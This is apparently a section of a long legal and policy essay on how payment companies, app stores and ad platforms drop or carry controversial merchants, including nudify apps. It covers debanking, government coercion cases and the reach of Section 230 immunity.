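Sex workers' organisations are defending a livelihood. Many large payment platforms forbid payments for sex work even where it is legal, according to Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond*. Workers fall back on cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. In one of the paper's case studies, a composite based on real experiences, a single mother almost misses her rent because a payment app has disabled her account with her earnings still in it. Many sex workers also blame FOSTA, a 2018 US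 law that opened websites to sex-trafficking claims, for the loss of places to advertise. But sex workers also have reasons to want action against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Hamilton and colleagues describe the theft and resharing of intimate pictures as a growing form of sexual abuse, and sex workers are among its most frequent targets.

Game developers depend on a few online shops, and those shops depend on card payments. "Debanking" is the refusal of financial services because of a customer's views or line of business. US politicians who oppose it mostly want to protect conservatives, gun sellers, coal companies and cryptocurrency firms. Adult businesses might benefit from their policies but have rarely been the reason for them.

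### How the pressure works

A card network earns only a few cents on each sale, and keeping a controversial merchant may bring legal fees and bad publicity that far outweigh that income. The network therefore has little reason to resist an official or campaign group that wants the merchant dropped. The campaign group has no power to ban the merchant directly, and the official may not either. The merchant usually has a contract that lets the company end the service, and gets no hearing first.

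The best-known example is WikiLeaks, which began publishing secret US diplomatic cables in late 2010. Senator Joe Lieberman urged companies to stop serving it, and the State Department said in a letter that WikiLeaks was holding the cables illegally. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa cut off donations within about ten days. EFF points out that nobody had charged WikiLeaks with a crime. WikiLeaks later claimed that the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue.

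Some payments resumed in 2013, after Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to honour its contract with the company that collected the donations. The court was enforcing that contract, so its ruling gave other publishers no general right to payment services. WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence secrets. His plea makes it harder to describe all of the site's activity as lawful, but the payment companies had stopped the payments years before any court considered the question.

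Public opposition sometimes gets payment companies to reverse their decisions quickly. In February 2012 PayPal threatened to drop Smashwords, an e-book publisher, unless it stopped selling fiction about rape, incest and bestiality, even though the books were legal. PayPal backed down after a coalition of free speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), campaigned against the demand.

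### Operation Choke Point

Officials can also press banks through routine supervision. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The department issued more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had already published a list of high-risk merchant categories that included ammunition dealers, pornographers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders, which are legal in most states, complained that banks were closing their accounts.

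People dispute how much of this was deliberate. The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential role in the Justice Department's operation, though some of its staff had discouraged banks from serving payday lenders. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017, and the FDIC settled a lawsuit by the lenders in 2019. None of these steps required banks to reopen accounts, and nobody has counted how many lawful businesses got theirs back.

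### When pressure becomes coercion

The US Supreme Court set the basic limit on government pressure on distributors in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court held that its notices amounted to unlawful censorship because distributors would not dare to ignore them.

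Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, used a similar method against Backpage, a classified advertising site with a large adult section. He had sued another such site, Craigslist, in 2009 and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official notepaper, demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage and mentioning the federal money-laundering law. Both companies did so within days, which also affected people paying for ordinary ads. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. EFF cites the decision as a precedent against financial censorship.

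The order did not require Visa or Mastercard to return to Backpage, and neither is known to have done so. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. The case therefore supports neutrality better as a limit on officials than as an example of an innocent merchant. Even if Dart was right about much of the site, he had no authority to shut it down with a letter.

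*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) clarified the rule. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, was investigating insurance endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law. The NRA alleged that after a 2018 school shooting she offered to overlook other violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped working with gun groups. She also wrote to banks and insurers about the reputational risks of serving such groups. Three insurers agreed to stop offering NRA-endorsed policies, including lawful ones.

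The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's claim to go ahead. Officials may criticise a group, try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, and enforce the law against those companies, but they may not use the threat of enforcement to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA won no damages from Vullo, because in 2025 an appeals court held that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials when the law was not clearly established at the time. The insurers' settlements still barred the policies.

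The 2025 letter from attorneys general to payment companies about deepfakes probably wasn't coercive, since it contained no threats. San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google were more forceful, but officials are allowed to threaten to enforce a statute that applies to the recipient. An attorney general who threatened a bank with an unrelated investigation unless it dropped every AI image editor would be much closer to Vullo's alleged conduct.

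### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

These limits apply only to governments. In July 2025 an Australian anti-pornography group, Collective Shout, got thousands of games delisted without any government demand. On 11 July it wrote to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies, asking them to stop processing payments for sites that sold games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse, according to the technology news site 404 Media. The letter's other signatories did not answer when 404 Media asked whether they had tried to verify its accusations.

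Four days later Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, changed its rules to require developers to satisfy the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. On 23 July the smaller shop itch.io removed all adult games from its search and browsing pages. Its founder apologised for the sudden disruption in a statement published in Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors*. An opinion piece, Xtra's *Steam and itch.io just delisted NSFW content*, said some games with LGBTQ themes but no sexual content were also marked for removal.

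Nobody in the payment chain accepted responsibility, so a developer would not have known which company to appeal to. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand. Stripe, which handled payments for itch.io, said its banking partners would not let it support sexually explicit content.

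At the end of July, itch.io began restoring free adult games to search, but paid ones had to wait while it looked for a payment processor that would accept them. Steam did not reverse its rule. A person interviewed by 404 Media thought itch.io had little choice, because losing its payment services could have shut down the site for everyone, including developers who had never made an adult game. The AI model site Civitai faced similar pressure that year.

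Some of the lost games depicted appalling things, but they were fiction. A nudified picture shows an identifiable person who never agreed to it, so it can't be defended as fiction, which is the main reason for tolerating an offensive game. But the process has the same weakness in both cases, because a campaign can persuade a processor to drop a site before anyone has established what most of its products do.

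### Apple's removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. It had more than a million users, according to EFF, which represents its creator, Joshua Aaron. In June 2025, senior officials began threatening to investigate and prosecute him. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that officials had "reached out to Apple today demanding" the app's removal, as quoted in EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026). Apple removed it the same day, citing safety risks that law enforcement had described. Because iPhone users in the United States normally install apps only from Apple's store, new users had no practical way to get it.

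Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December. The government argued that Apple might have had its own reasons for removing ICEBlock and that nobody had threatened the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Aaron v. Bondi*. The court record showed no ruling on those arguments by mid-November 2026, and the app does not appear to have returned to the store.

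In a separate case, the operators of a similar app, Eyes Up, and of a Chicago Facebook group did get a ruling. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably coerced Apple into removing the app and Facebook into removing the group, according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) quotes his finding that officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and made "thinly veiled threats". Law & Crime reports that before the takedown, Facebook's moderators had found only five posts or comments that broke its rules, out of thousands in the group.

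Alonso's injunction stopped the officials from applying further pressure but left Apple and Facebook to decide whether to restore anything they had removed, according to The Indiana Lawyer. The government settled the case in November, AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports.

The plaintiffs had unusually good evidence because officials boasted about what they had done. By contrast, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with social networks because the plaintiffs there could not link those contacts to the removal of particular posts of theirs. An official who makes the same demand in a private phone call may leave no evidence for the person cut off, who often doesn't know about the call.

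### The fair banking order

Two months before its demand to Apple, the same administration told financial companies to stop dropping lawful customers. President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, condemned refusals of service based on political affiliation, religious belief or lawful business activity. An executive order directs government agencies, so it does not by itself give a rejected merchant the right to an account. In the same month, the Small Business Administration ordered the banks in its lending network to stop debanking, according to Independent Banker's *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities*.

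The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then reviewed the nine largest. In preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) listed nine sectors whose access to banking services these banks had restricted between 2020 and 2023, including adult entertainment. Some banks refused that industry certain services, and others required extra approval. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Debanking Report May Pave Way to Porn Payments* (2026) described the findings as a possible opening for an industry that banks have long turned away.

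The OCC's full report, released on 14 October 2026, found that all nine banks had policies that may have led customers to lose access because of their beliefs or lawful business. Comptroller Jonathan Gould went further, calling it "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. He also said that the government was not forcing banks to serve everyone and that it wanted them to judge each customer on objective measures of risk, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The OCC is considering further rule changes.

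The main binding rule so far restrains regulators. Since 9 June 2026, the OCC and FDIC may not criticise a bank over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will give it a bad name. Nor may they press a bank to close an account because of the customer's protected speech, or solely because the customer does lawful but politically disfavoured business. In the notice announcing the rule, the FDIC (2026) and OCC report that reputation-risk ratings did not help predict which banks would fail. The Federal Reserve had proposed similar restrictions on itself, according to its *Regulatory Developments* page, and in June it joined the other two agencies in deleting the term from shared guidance (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026).

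The government has pressed payment companies under a different law. On 26 March 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about debanking. In the letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) argued that cutting off law-abiding people for their political or religious views could be an unfair practice under consumer protection law, and that letting banks on the network do the same could be one too. The letters cited press reports about PayPal and Stripe, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). No court has tested the theory against a card network. In October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised its own enforcement. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that this could exceed the bureau's authority.

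Seven months earlier, state attorneys general had written to three of the four companies asking them to turn away deepfake sellers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes the tension with banks' long-standing duty to keep criminals out of the financial system.

The two demands are easy to reconcile for a site that sells only nudification. Nudification is not a political or religious view, and Visa can point to its own rules and to the laws against such sites. None of the federal measures prevents a bank from dropping a merchant on its own initiative. The demands are harder to reconcile for dual-use apps. A bank that dropped every AI photo editor because of bad headlines would be doing roughly what the OCC criticised in its report. Testing each editor would satisfy both sets of officials, but it costs more.

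### Whether nudified images are lawful

Opponents of nudify apps reply that neutrality protects lawful activity, and that many places outlaw making sexual images of people without their consent. This is only partly right, because many laws punish sharing such an image but not making one and keeping it.

| Law | Making a sexual image without sharing it | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, adults pictured | Not a specific crime | Crime since 2025 |
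| US federal law, real children pictured | Crime if the image is sexually explicit | Crime |
| Texas | Crime, under a ban on producing deepfakes | Crime |
| England and Wales | Crime since early 2026 | Crime since 2024 |
| Australian federal law, adults pictured | Not a specific crime | Crime since 2024 |
| EU directive, for national laws due by June 2027 | No crime required | Crime required if the image is made public and likely to cause serious harm |
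| South Korea | Crime, as are possessing and viewing it | Crime |

An app store or bank may also be serving an illegal product even where the customer commits no crime, because Minnesota, the UK and the EU have laws against nudify tools themselves. A neutral company that operates everywhere would therefore have to block a nudify site's customers in some places but could still serve them in others.

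In the United States, any of these laws must also survive the First Amendment, which protects most images unless they fall within a recognised exception or the government has a strong enough reason to restrict them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child. It distinguished this material from pictures altered to show an identifiable child, which can injure that child. Several federal appeals courts have since held that the Constitution does not protect such altered pictures. Another, in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), thought they were protected speech but upheld the conviction because the government's interest in protecting the child was strong enough.

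Courts have given less guidance on fake images of adults. State supreme courts in Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate pictures, mostly because those laws protect privacy. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to a nudified picture, which does not reveal what the person's body looks like. The injury is closer to defamation when viewers believe the picture is real, and to sexual harassment when they know it is fake. No US appeals court appears to have decided which constitutional test applies to a law against sexual deepfakes of adults.

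Private use is the most doubtful case. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone for merely possessing obscene material at home. A federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that decision in 2025 when he dismissed a charge of possessing AI-generated obscene images of children who did not exist, though he let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. The government appealed. A court could well uphold a law against making nudified pictures of adults, because real people have a stronger claim to protection than fictional children. But an American bank cannot assume that every picture a merchant sells is already illegal.

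The case for neutrality is weak for dedicated nudify sites, because their product wrongs someone in nearly every sale and a growing number of laws forbid it. The case is much stronger for general photo editors, adult businesses that use consenting performers, and AI tools that create fictional characters, because a nervous bank could easily group them all with nudify sites.

### What neutrality advocates would accept

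A neutral app store or payment processor can still obey court orders. The Manila Principles, which EFF and other groups published in 2015, would let governments force an intermediary to restrict content only after an independent court has found it unlawful. Under the principles, the order should be no wider than necessary, and the person affected should have a right to be heard. A British disruption order comes close to this model. So would a US judgment that a particular app is an illegal nudification service, followed by an order to the stores and processors that serve it.

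Courts may be too slow to stop an app that can harm a classroom of girls in an afternoon. San Francisco took nine months to get its first settlement with a nudify operator. A judge can grant an emergency injunction within days, but would still need evidence of what the app does, and the developer could relaunch it under another name. An order that also covered copies of the app would help against relaunches, if it defined copies narrowly enough to exclude competing photo editors.

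Advocates want companies to publish rules, give reasons and allow appeals for the decisions they make themselves. Hamilton and colleagues note that platforms rarely tell sex workers clearly what will get them removed. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, including app stores, to explain removals and let the affected business complain, then go to an outside dispute body if the complaint fails. Under similar rules for payment companies, which the Act does not cover, the itch.io developers would at least have learned which company had objected and why.

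Sex workers and game developers also need access to money they have earned. A processor could hold disputed funds during an appeal, which would protect an honest merchant without paying the operator of a nudify app who is about to disappear.

Laws that require neutrality could face a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social network's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. Apple could argue that choosing apps for its store is similar. A payment processor would have more difficulty making that argument, because customers don't usually see a card transaction as Visa's opinion of what they bought. Fair-access laws are therefore likely to be easier to defend for payments than for app stores, and easier still if they only require that rejected businesses get an explanation and an appeal. A dedicated nudify site would gain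 little from an appeal, because it would have to show the reviewer what it sells.

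## Does Section 230 protect these companies?

An American company sued over someone else's nudify app will usually raise Section 230 as its first defense. Its immunity is strong for a store that only lists an app. It is less certain for an ad platform whose software helps make an advertisement, and it may not cover payments at all. Losing the immunity does not make a company liable, because the plaintiff still has to show that the company broke a law.

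Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Legislators wanted to let companies remove offensive material without becoming responsible for everything they missed. They also feared that lawsuits would ruin young internet companies and reduce online speech, as the opening speaker recalled at a March 2026 Senate hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press.

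### The test and its exceptions

Section 230 protects companies that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith, so Apple faces little legal risk from a developer whose undressing app it removes. Companies rely on a separate protection when victims sue over material left online, and that protection has three elements.

To be protected, the company must provide or use an "interactive computer service". The Congressional Research Service sets out the definition, which covers almost any system that lets many users access a server. App stores and ad platforms nearly always qualify.

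The information must also come from someone else. A company loses protection for content it helped create or develop, even in part. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, this means contributing materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. An app store that made neither the app nor the picture meets this requirement, but a nudify developer probably doesn't, because its own software makes the picture.

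Finally, Section 230 blocks only claims that treat the company as a publisher or speaker. Under *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit decision, a claim does this if the legal duty arises from the company's role as a publisher, or if the company could comply only by monitoring other people's content.

Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, as Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* points out, which is why the record companies could sue Cox over copyright. FOSTA added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims. But there is no exception for state criminal law, and Section 230 overrides Minnesota's ban and AB 621 wherever they conflict with it.

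Courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception covers the right of publicity, a state-law right. The Ninth Circuit says it does not. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), which concerned a newscaster whose photograph appeared in a dating ad. Even in those states, someone with no public profile might struggle to show that her image had commercial value.

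### Listing and reviewing apps

Courts have generally treated an app store's choice of apps as publishing. In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), a former US ambassador sued Google for carrying the messaging app Telegram, which he said extremists were using to threaten Jews. He argued that Google was ignoring its own rules for developers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case under Section 230 because the claims would have made Google responsible for what Telegram's users posted. Campaigners who accuse Apple and Google of not enforcing their bans on nudify apps would face the same objection in court.

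Section 230 gives an app store less protection for its own statements. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), customers sued after losing cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked claims over Apple's review and distribution of the app, but not claims that Apple had misled customers about how safe its store was. The claims about safety still failed because the customers had not described the alleged deception in enough detail. A woman suing over a nudified picture of herself would have a further problem, because she did not download the app in reliance on anything Apple said.

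### The casino-app cases

Payments are the main gap in a store's protection. The leading litigation concerns social casinos, apps where players buy virtual chips to bet on simulated slot machines but can never cash out their winnings. One player estimated he had spent $220,000. Players sued Apple, Google and Meta, which required the apps to use their payment systems and took 30% of each sale.

In 2022 Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Section 230 blocked claims over promoting the apps and helping their developers increase revenue, but not claims over processing payments. The Ninth Circuit dismissed a first appeal on procedural grounds. Davila reached the same conclusion about payments in September 2025, in *In Re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation*.

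He first considered where the duty came from. The players relied on laws that allegedly barred the companies from processing illegal gambling payments. He reasoned that taking a payment is a private transaction and an ordinary business activity, like hiring workers or paying taxes. A store can publish an app without handling its payments. The same duty would bind PayPal, Square and Stripe, which are "plainly not publishers".

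The companies replied that they would have to monitor apps to comply, since nobody keeps an official list of social casinos. Davila answered that they could stop processing in-app payments altogether and let developers use other firms. This might cost each company millions or billions of dollars, but under Ninth Circuit precedent a duty requires monitoring only if there is no other way to comply.

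This is the weakest part of the ruling. By the same reasoning, an ad platform could avoid monitoring ads by not selling any, so the argument needs a limit. Davila limited it by treating payments as separable from publishing, but the companies could argue that billing is integral to a modern app store. He acknowledged that no precedent explained how to decide whether monitoring was necessary, and that another court might well have disagreed.

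Davila therefore sent his rulings to the Ninth Circuit for early review. In its opening brief, Meta (2026) describes the case as an attempt to hold it liable for hosting other people's games. EPIC filed a brief supporting the players' argument that processing illegal payments is different from publishing. *Ninth Circuit Wilkinson v. Meta and Custodero v. Apple* (2026), a brief from the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that the players' claim is really one of aiding and abetting, and that it fails as one. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by early December 2026.

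### Why San Francisco stresses payments

The casino rulings explain the emphasis in San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google. Under Davila's approach, a claim over listing or promoting the 13 apps would fail, but a claim over billing for them could proceed. In *Calise*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a claim for money Meta had earned from scam ads because the money came from publishing them. Davila reasoned that a commission on payments does not come from publishing, a distinction that could greatly help a victim claiming a store's profits under AB 621.

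San Francisco would also have an advantage over the casino players. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city law that barred rental sites from taking bookings for unlicensed homes. The sites could check each booking against the city's register without monitoring their listings. An AB 621 notice could work like that register, because it names the app, so the store can stop billing for it without examining any others.

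Even if the city wins this point completely, it might get less than it wants, because the reasoning supports an order to stop taking payments but not an order to remove the app. A developer could leave the app in the store and charge customers on its own website. If the Ninth Circuit sides with the companies, the city could lose the payment argument as well.

### Who creates an advertisement

Whether to run an ad is normally a publisher's decision, and Section 230 has no exception for paid ads. In June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore held that the law protected Meta from two property owners' claims over fraudulent housing ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*. Claimants have done better when they allege that Meta helped make the ad.

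Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, learned in 2019 that Facebook ads were using his name and face to promote fraudulent investments. After complaining repeatedly, he sued. He alleged that Meta's software assembled the ads from material scammers supplied, mixed and matched images and text, and used generative AI to produce versions that people were more likely to click.

In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts allowed Forrest's claims for negligence and misuse of his likeness to continue. Section 230 is a defence, so Meta had to show that it applied. At that stage the judge had to assume that Forrest's allegations were true, and those allegations left open the possibility that Meta's tools had contributed to what made the ads illegal. In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticises the judge for accepting vague claims about what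 the tools did. He compares the case to *Goddard v. Google*, in which Section 230 protected Google even though it had allegedly made suggestions to advertisers.

Some of the evidence that would settle the question is missing. In August 2026 the court found that Meta was grossly negligent in failing to preserve data on how its tools had altered the ads. Where the records are incomplete, the court will infer that Meta used every alteration its software had prepared. That will help Forrest at trial, but other claimants would have to prove their own facts.

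Two rulings by Judge Richard Seeborg on 24 March 2026 show where the boundary may lie. Both concerned ads for fraudulent share schemes.

- In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that a Meta tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the wording was its own creation even if scammers had inspired it.
- In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses appeared in the ads complained that Meta's algorithms had spread them. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had created the false endorsements and Meta's targeting tools were neutral. Meta was still relying on Section 230 against the plaintiffs in August, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*.

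Section 230 therefore seems to protect a company that targets nudify ads at likely customers, but it may not protect one whose AI writes the ads. Even then, a woman in a nudified picture has a harder case than Forrest. The scam ads harmed him directly by using his face. An ad for a nudify app usually doesn't show the woman, who is harmed later, when a customer uses the app. A court might decide that Meta's AI contributed to the ad but not to the picture. Minnesota's advertising ban could help her because it makes it unlawful just to promote the app.

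Chiu's letter to Meta about ads containing child sexual abuse material has firmer support. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Twitter had failed to report such material promptly to proceed. A company must report the material only once it has actual knowledge of it, so it can comply without monitoring for it.

### When a company breaks its own promises

In *Calise*, Facebook users who had fallen for scam ads sued Meta, arguing that its terms of service committed it to act against such ads. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block their contract claims. If Meta had agreed to "take appropriate action", its duty came from the agreement, Stieber (2024) reports. The court did block their claims for negligence and unfair competition, which rested on Meta's role as a publisher.

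The same court applied this reasoning to false statements in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024). Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, had told users that it would unmask and ban bullies. The court let misrepresentation claims proceed but blocked claims that the app was dangerously designed.

A company's promises are a narrow basis for holding it accountable. In *Bouck*, Seeborg rejected a contract claim because he read Meta's terms as restricting users and stating general aims, not committing Meta to any concrete step. A company can also rewrite its terms to promise less. And a person in a nudified picture may have no contract with the store or platform that served the app's customer. A state attorney general could more easily challenge a false safety claim, because under consumer protection law it is often enough to show that the company misled the public.

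### Whether payment companies are covered

No appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 covers a card network or an acquiring bank. Either could argue that merchants reach its servers over the internet, which might satisfy the first element, but it would have more trouble showing that a claim over card payments treats it as a publisher. Davila's remark about PayPal, Square and Stripe is the most direct guidance available, but it does not bind other courts, and none of those companies was a defendant.

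Whether Section 230 protects a payment processor could depend on what the claimant wants. A demand that the processor close a named nudify site's account concerns a business relationship, but requiring it to inspect every picture its merchants sell looks much more like monitoring. Section 230 might protect the processor from the second demand if it qualifies as an interactive computer service.

Payment companies have usually won without Section 230 immunity, as Visa and Mastercard did against Perfect 10. In 2010 an Illinois court rejected a claim against Mastercard for gambling losses, because the law allowed recovery only from a "winner" and Mastercard's fee did not depend on the bets.

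### Why losing immunity is not enough

The casino players had the same difficulty. Davila ruled that Section 230 did not protect Apple, Google and Meta, but he dismissed most of the claims against them. He found that the companies were not "winners", since they earned their commission whether players won or lost. California's courts have also long refused to hear gambling-related claims. And the players had not shown that the companies helped to run the casinos, which a racketeering claim requires. Some consumer protection claims and a few claims under state gambling laws survived.

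The investors in *Bouck* overcame Section 230 by arguing that Meta created false statements about shares, but they later lost because of that argument. In June 2026, Seeborg ruled that it made the case a securities suit, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes this as a familiar pattern in the Ninth Circuit, where plaintiffs get past Section 230 but fail on the claim itself.

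A victim of a nudify app would need a claim such as one under AB 621, or proof of aiding and abetting that satisfies *Taamneh*. *Bouck* is some help in proving aiding and abetting. Meta said that no person had looked at the ad because its ad review was automated. Seeborg did not let Meta claim ignorance, because it had chosen to have software do the review. Goldman thinks Seeborg should have explained when an automated review counts as a company's knowledge.

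Companies now have to defend more of these claims for longer. On 10 August 2026, in a case about social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early must generally wait until the case ends to appeal. The casino companies could appeal sooner only because Davila asked the higher court to step in.

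### Keeping or narrowing the immunity

Supporters of Section 230 value it mostly for ending weak cases quickly. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, calls early dismissal the key to the law and thinks the August ruling made the law much less useful. A long lawsuit is an expense for Google but could close a small app store. Public Knowledge also warns that companies would remove too much. *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* adds that the reform bills don't specify what standard should replace the immunity.

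Critics reply that early dismissal keeps evidence hidden. A resolution introduced in the California State Assembly, *CA AR117*, says that most cases end before anyone can discover how platforms handle safety. *Forrest* supports this point, since Meta's lost data came to light only because the case was not dismissed early. Critics also object that companies claim constitutional protection for their editorial choices, then disclaim responsibility for those choices when sued. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes Justice Clarence Thomas making this objection.

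The case for narrowing Section 230 is strongest for ads and payments. A company that sells an ad or bills for an app has agreed to a specific transaction and earns money from it, so it is not much like a site that hosts millions of unpaid posts. The case is harder to make for app listings, because an app can itself be political speech, as ICEBlock was.

### Bills in Congress

The furthest-reaching option is repeal. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Lindsey Graham with nine co-sponsors from both parties, would end the immunity two years after becoming law. The sponsors want people harmed online to be able to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*. App stores and ad platforms would lose their main defence, but little would change for payment companies. The First Amendment would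 still limit what courts and legislatures could demand. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) notes that laws requiring platforms to remove content because of its subject usually face the strictest test.

The SAFE TECH Act would have removed ads and other paid content from Section 230, according to the Augusta Free Press. For cases about nudify ads, this would work better than repealing Section 230, since ordinary posts would stay protected and plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove that Meta's software wrote the ad. The change could also cover app stores, depending on whether a developer's fees and commissions counted as payment for the listing.

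Under the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025), a company would keep its immunity only while it runs a reasonable process against cyberstalking and "intimate privacy violations", which include making or sharing a realistic sexual deepfake without consent. The process would have to prevent such abuse as far as practicable, handle removal requests, preserve evidence for legal proceedings and block content that a court has found unlawful. Read literally, the Act would make a company without such a process lose its immunity for every kind of claim, not only those about intimate images.

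The bill would also treat content made with a generative model as partly the work of whoever used the model to create or develop it. That would write something like the *Bouck* ruling into the statute, but it would not make a store the creator of an app it merely lists. A press release from the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss (2025) shows that the bill's sponsors had nudify apps in mind. Danielle Citron, vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told the Deseret News (2025) that now is the time to reform Section 230. Public Knowledge objects that a vague duty of reasonableness would push companies to remove anything doubtful. The bill doesn't say what a store must do about an app that makes images but never publishes them, so regulators or courts would have to decide.

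None of the bills below had become law by early December 2026. The table lists the last recorded step for each. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Bill | Change | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset Section 230 Act | Repeal after two years | In the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act | Repeal after 31 December 2026 | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
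| Rep. Patronis's repeal bill | Repeal | Introduced in the House |
| SAFE TECH Act | No immunity for paid content | Lapsed with an earlier Congress; no new version by October 2025 |
| Deepfake Liability Act | Immunity conditional on a duty of care | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| STOP CSAM Act | Exception for knowingly or recklessly hosting or facilitating child sexual abuse material | Awaiting a Senate vote; House version in committee |
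| Online Consumer Protection Act | Exception for breaches of new rules on terms of service and consumer protection | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Algorithm Accountability Act | Duty of care for recommendation algorithms | Introduced in the Senate |

Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* lists several other bills, mostly about political bias, elections or government pressure on platforms. The DEFIANCE Act instead targets those responsible for sexual deepfakes. It passed the Senate in January 2026 and was then waiting for the House, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It could give victims a claim they now lack, but an app store or ad platform could still raise Section 230 as a defense.

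Until Congress acts or the Ninth Circuit rules on the casino apps, a company's protection depends mainly on which of its activities a claimant challenges.

| Intermediary | Conduct | Likely immunity | Leading authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Listing, reviewing or promoting an app | Strong | *Ginsberg*; *Diep*; 2022 casino ruling |
| App store | Billing for an app and taking a commission | Weak, but under appeal | 2025 casino ruling; *HomeAway* |
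| App store | Misleading customers about safety | None | *Diep*; *Bride v. Yolo* |
| Ad platform | Approving or targeting an ad | Strong | *Calise*; *Suddeth* |
| Ad platform | Generating an ad's unlawful text or images | Weak | *Forrest*; *Bouck* |
| Ad platform | Breaking a binding promise to act | None | *Calise* |
| Ad platform | Failing to report known child sexual abuse material | None | *Doe v. Twitter* |
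| Card network, acquirer or processor | Handling a merchant's payments | Probably none | No direct appellate ruling; 2025 casino ruling by analogy |

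## Can app stores keep harmful AI apps out?

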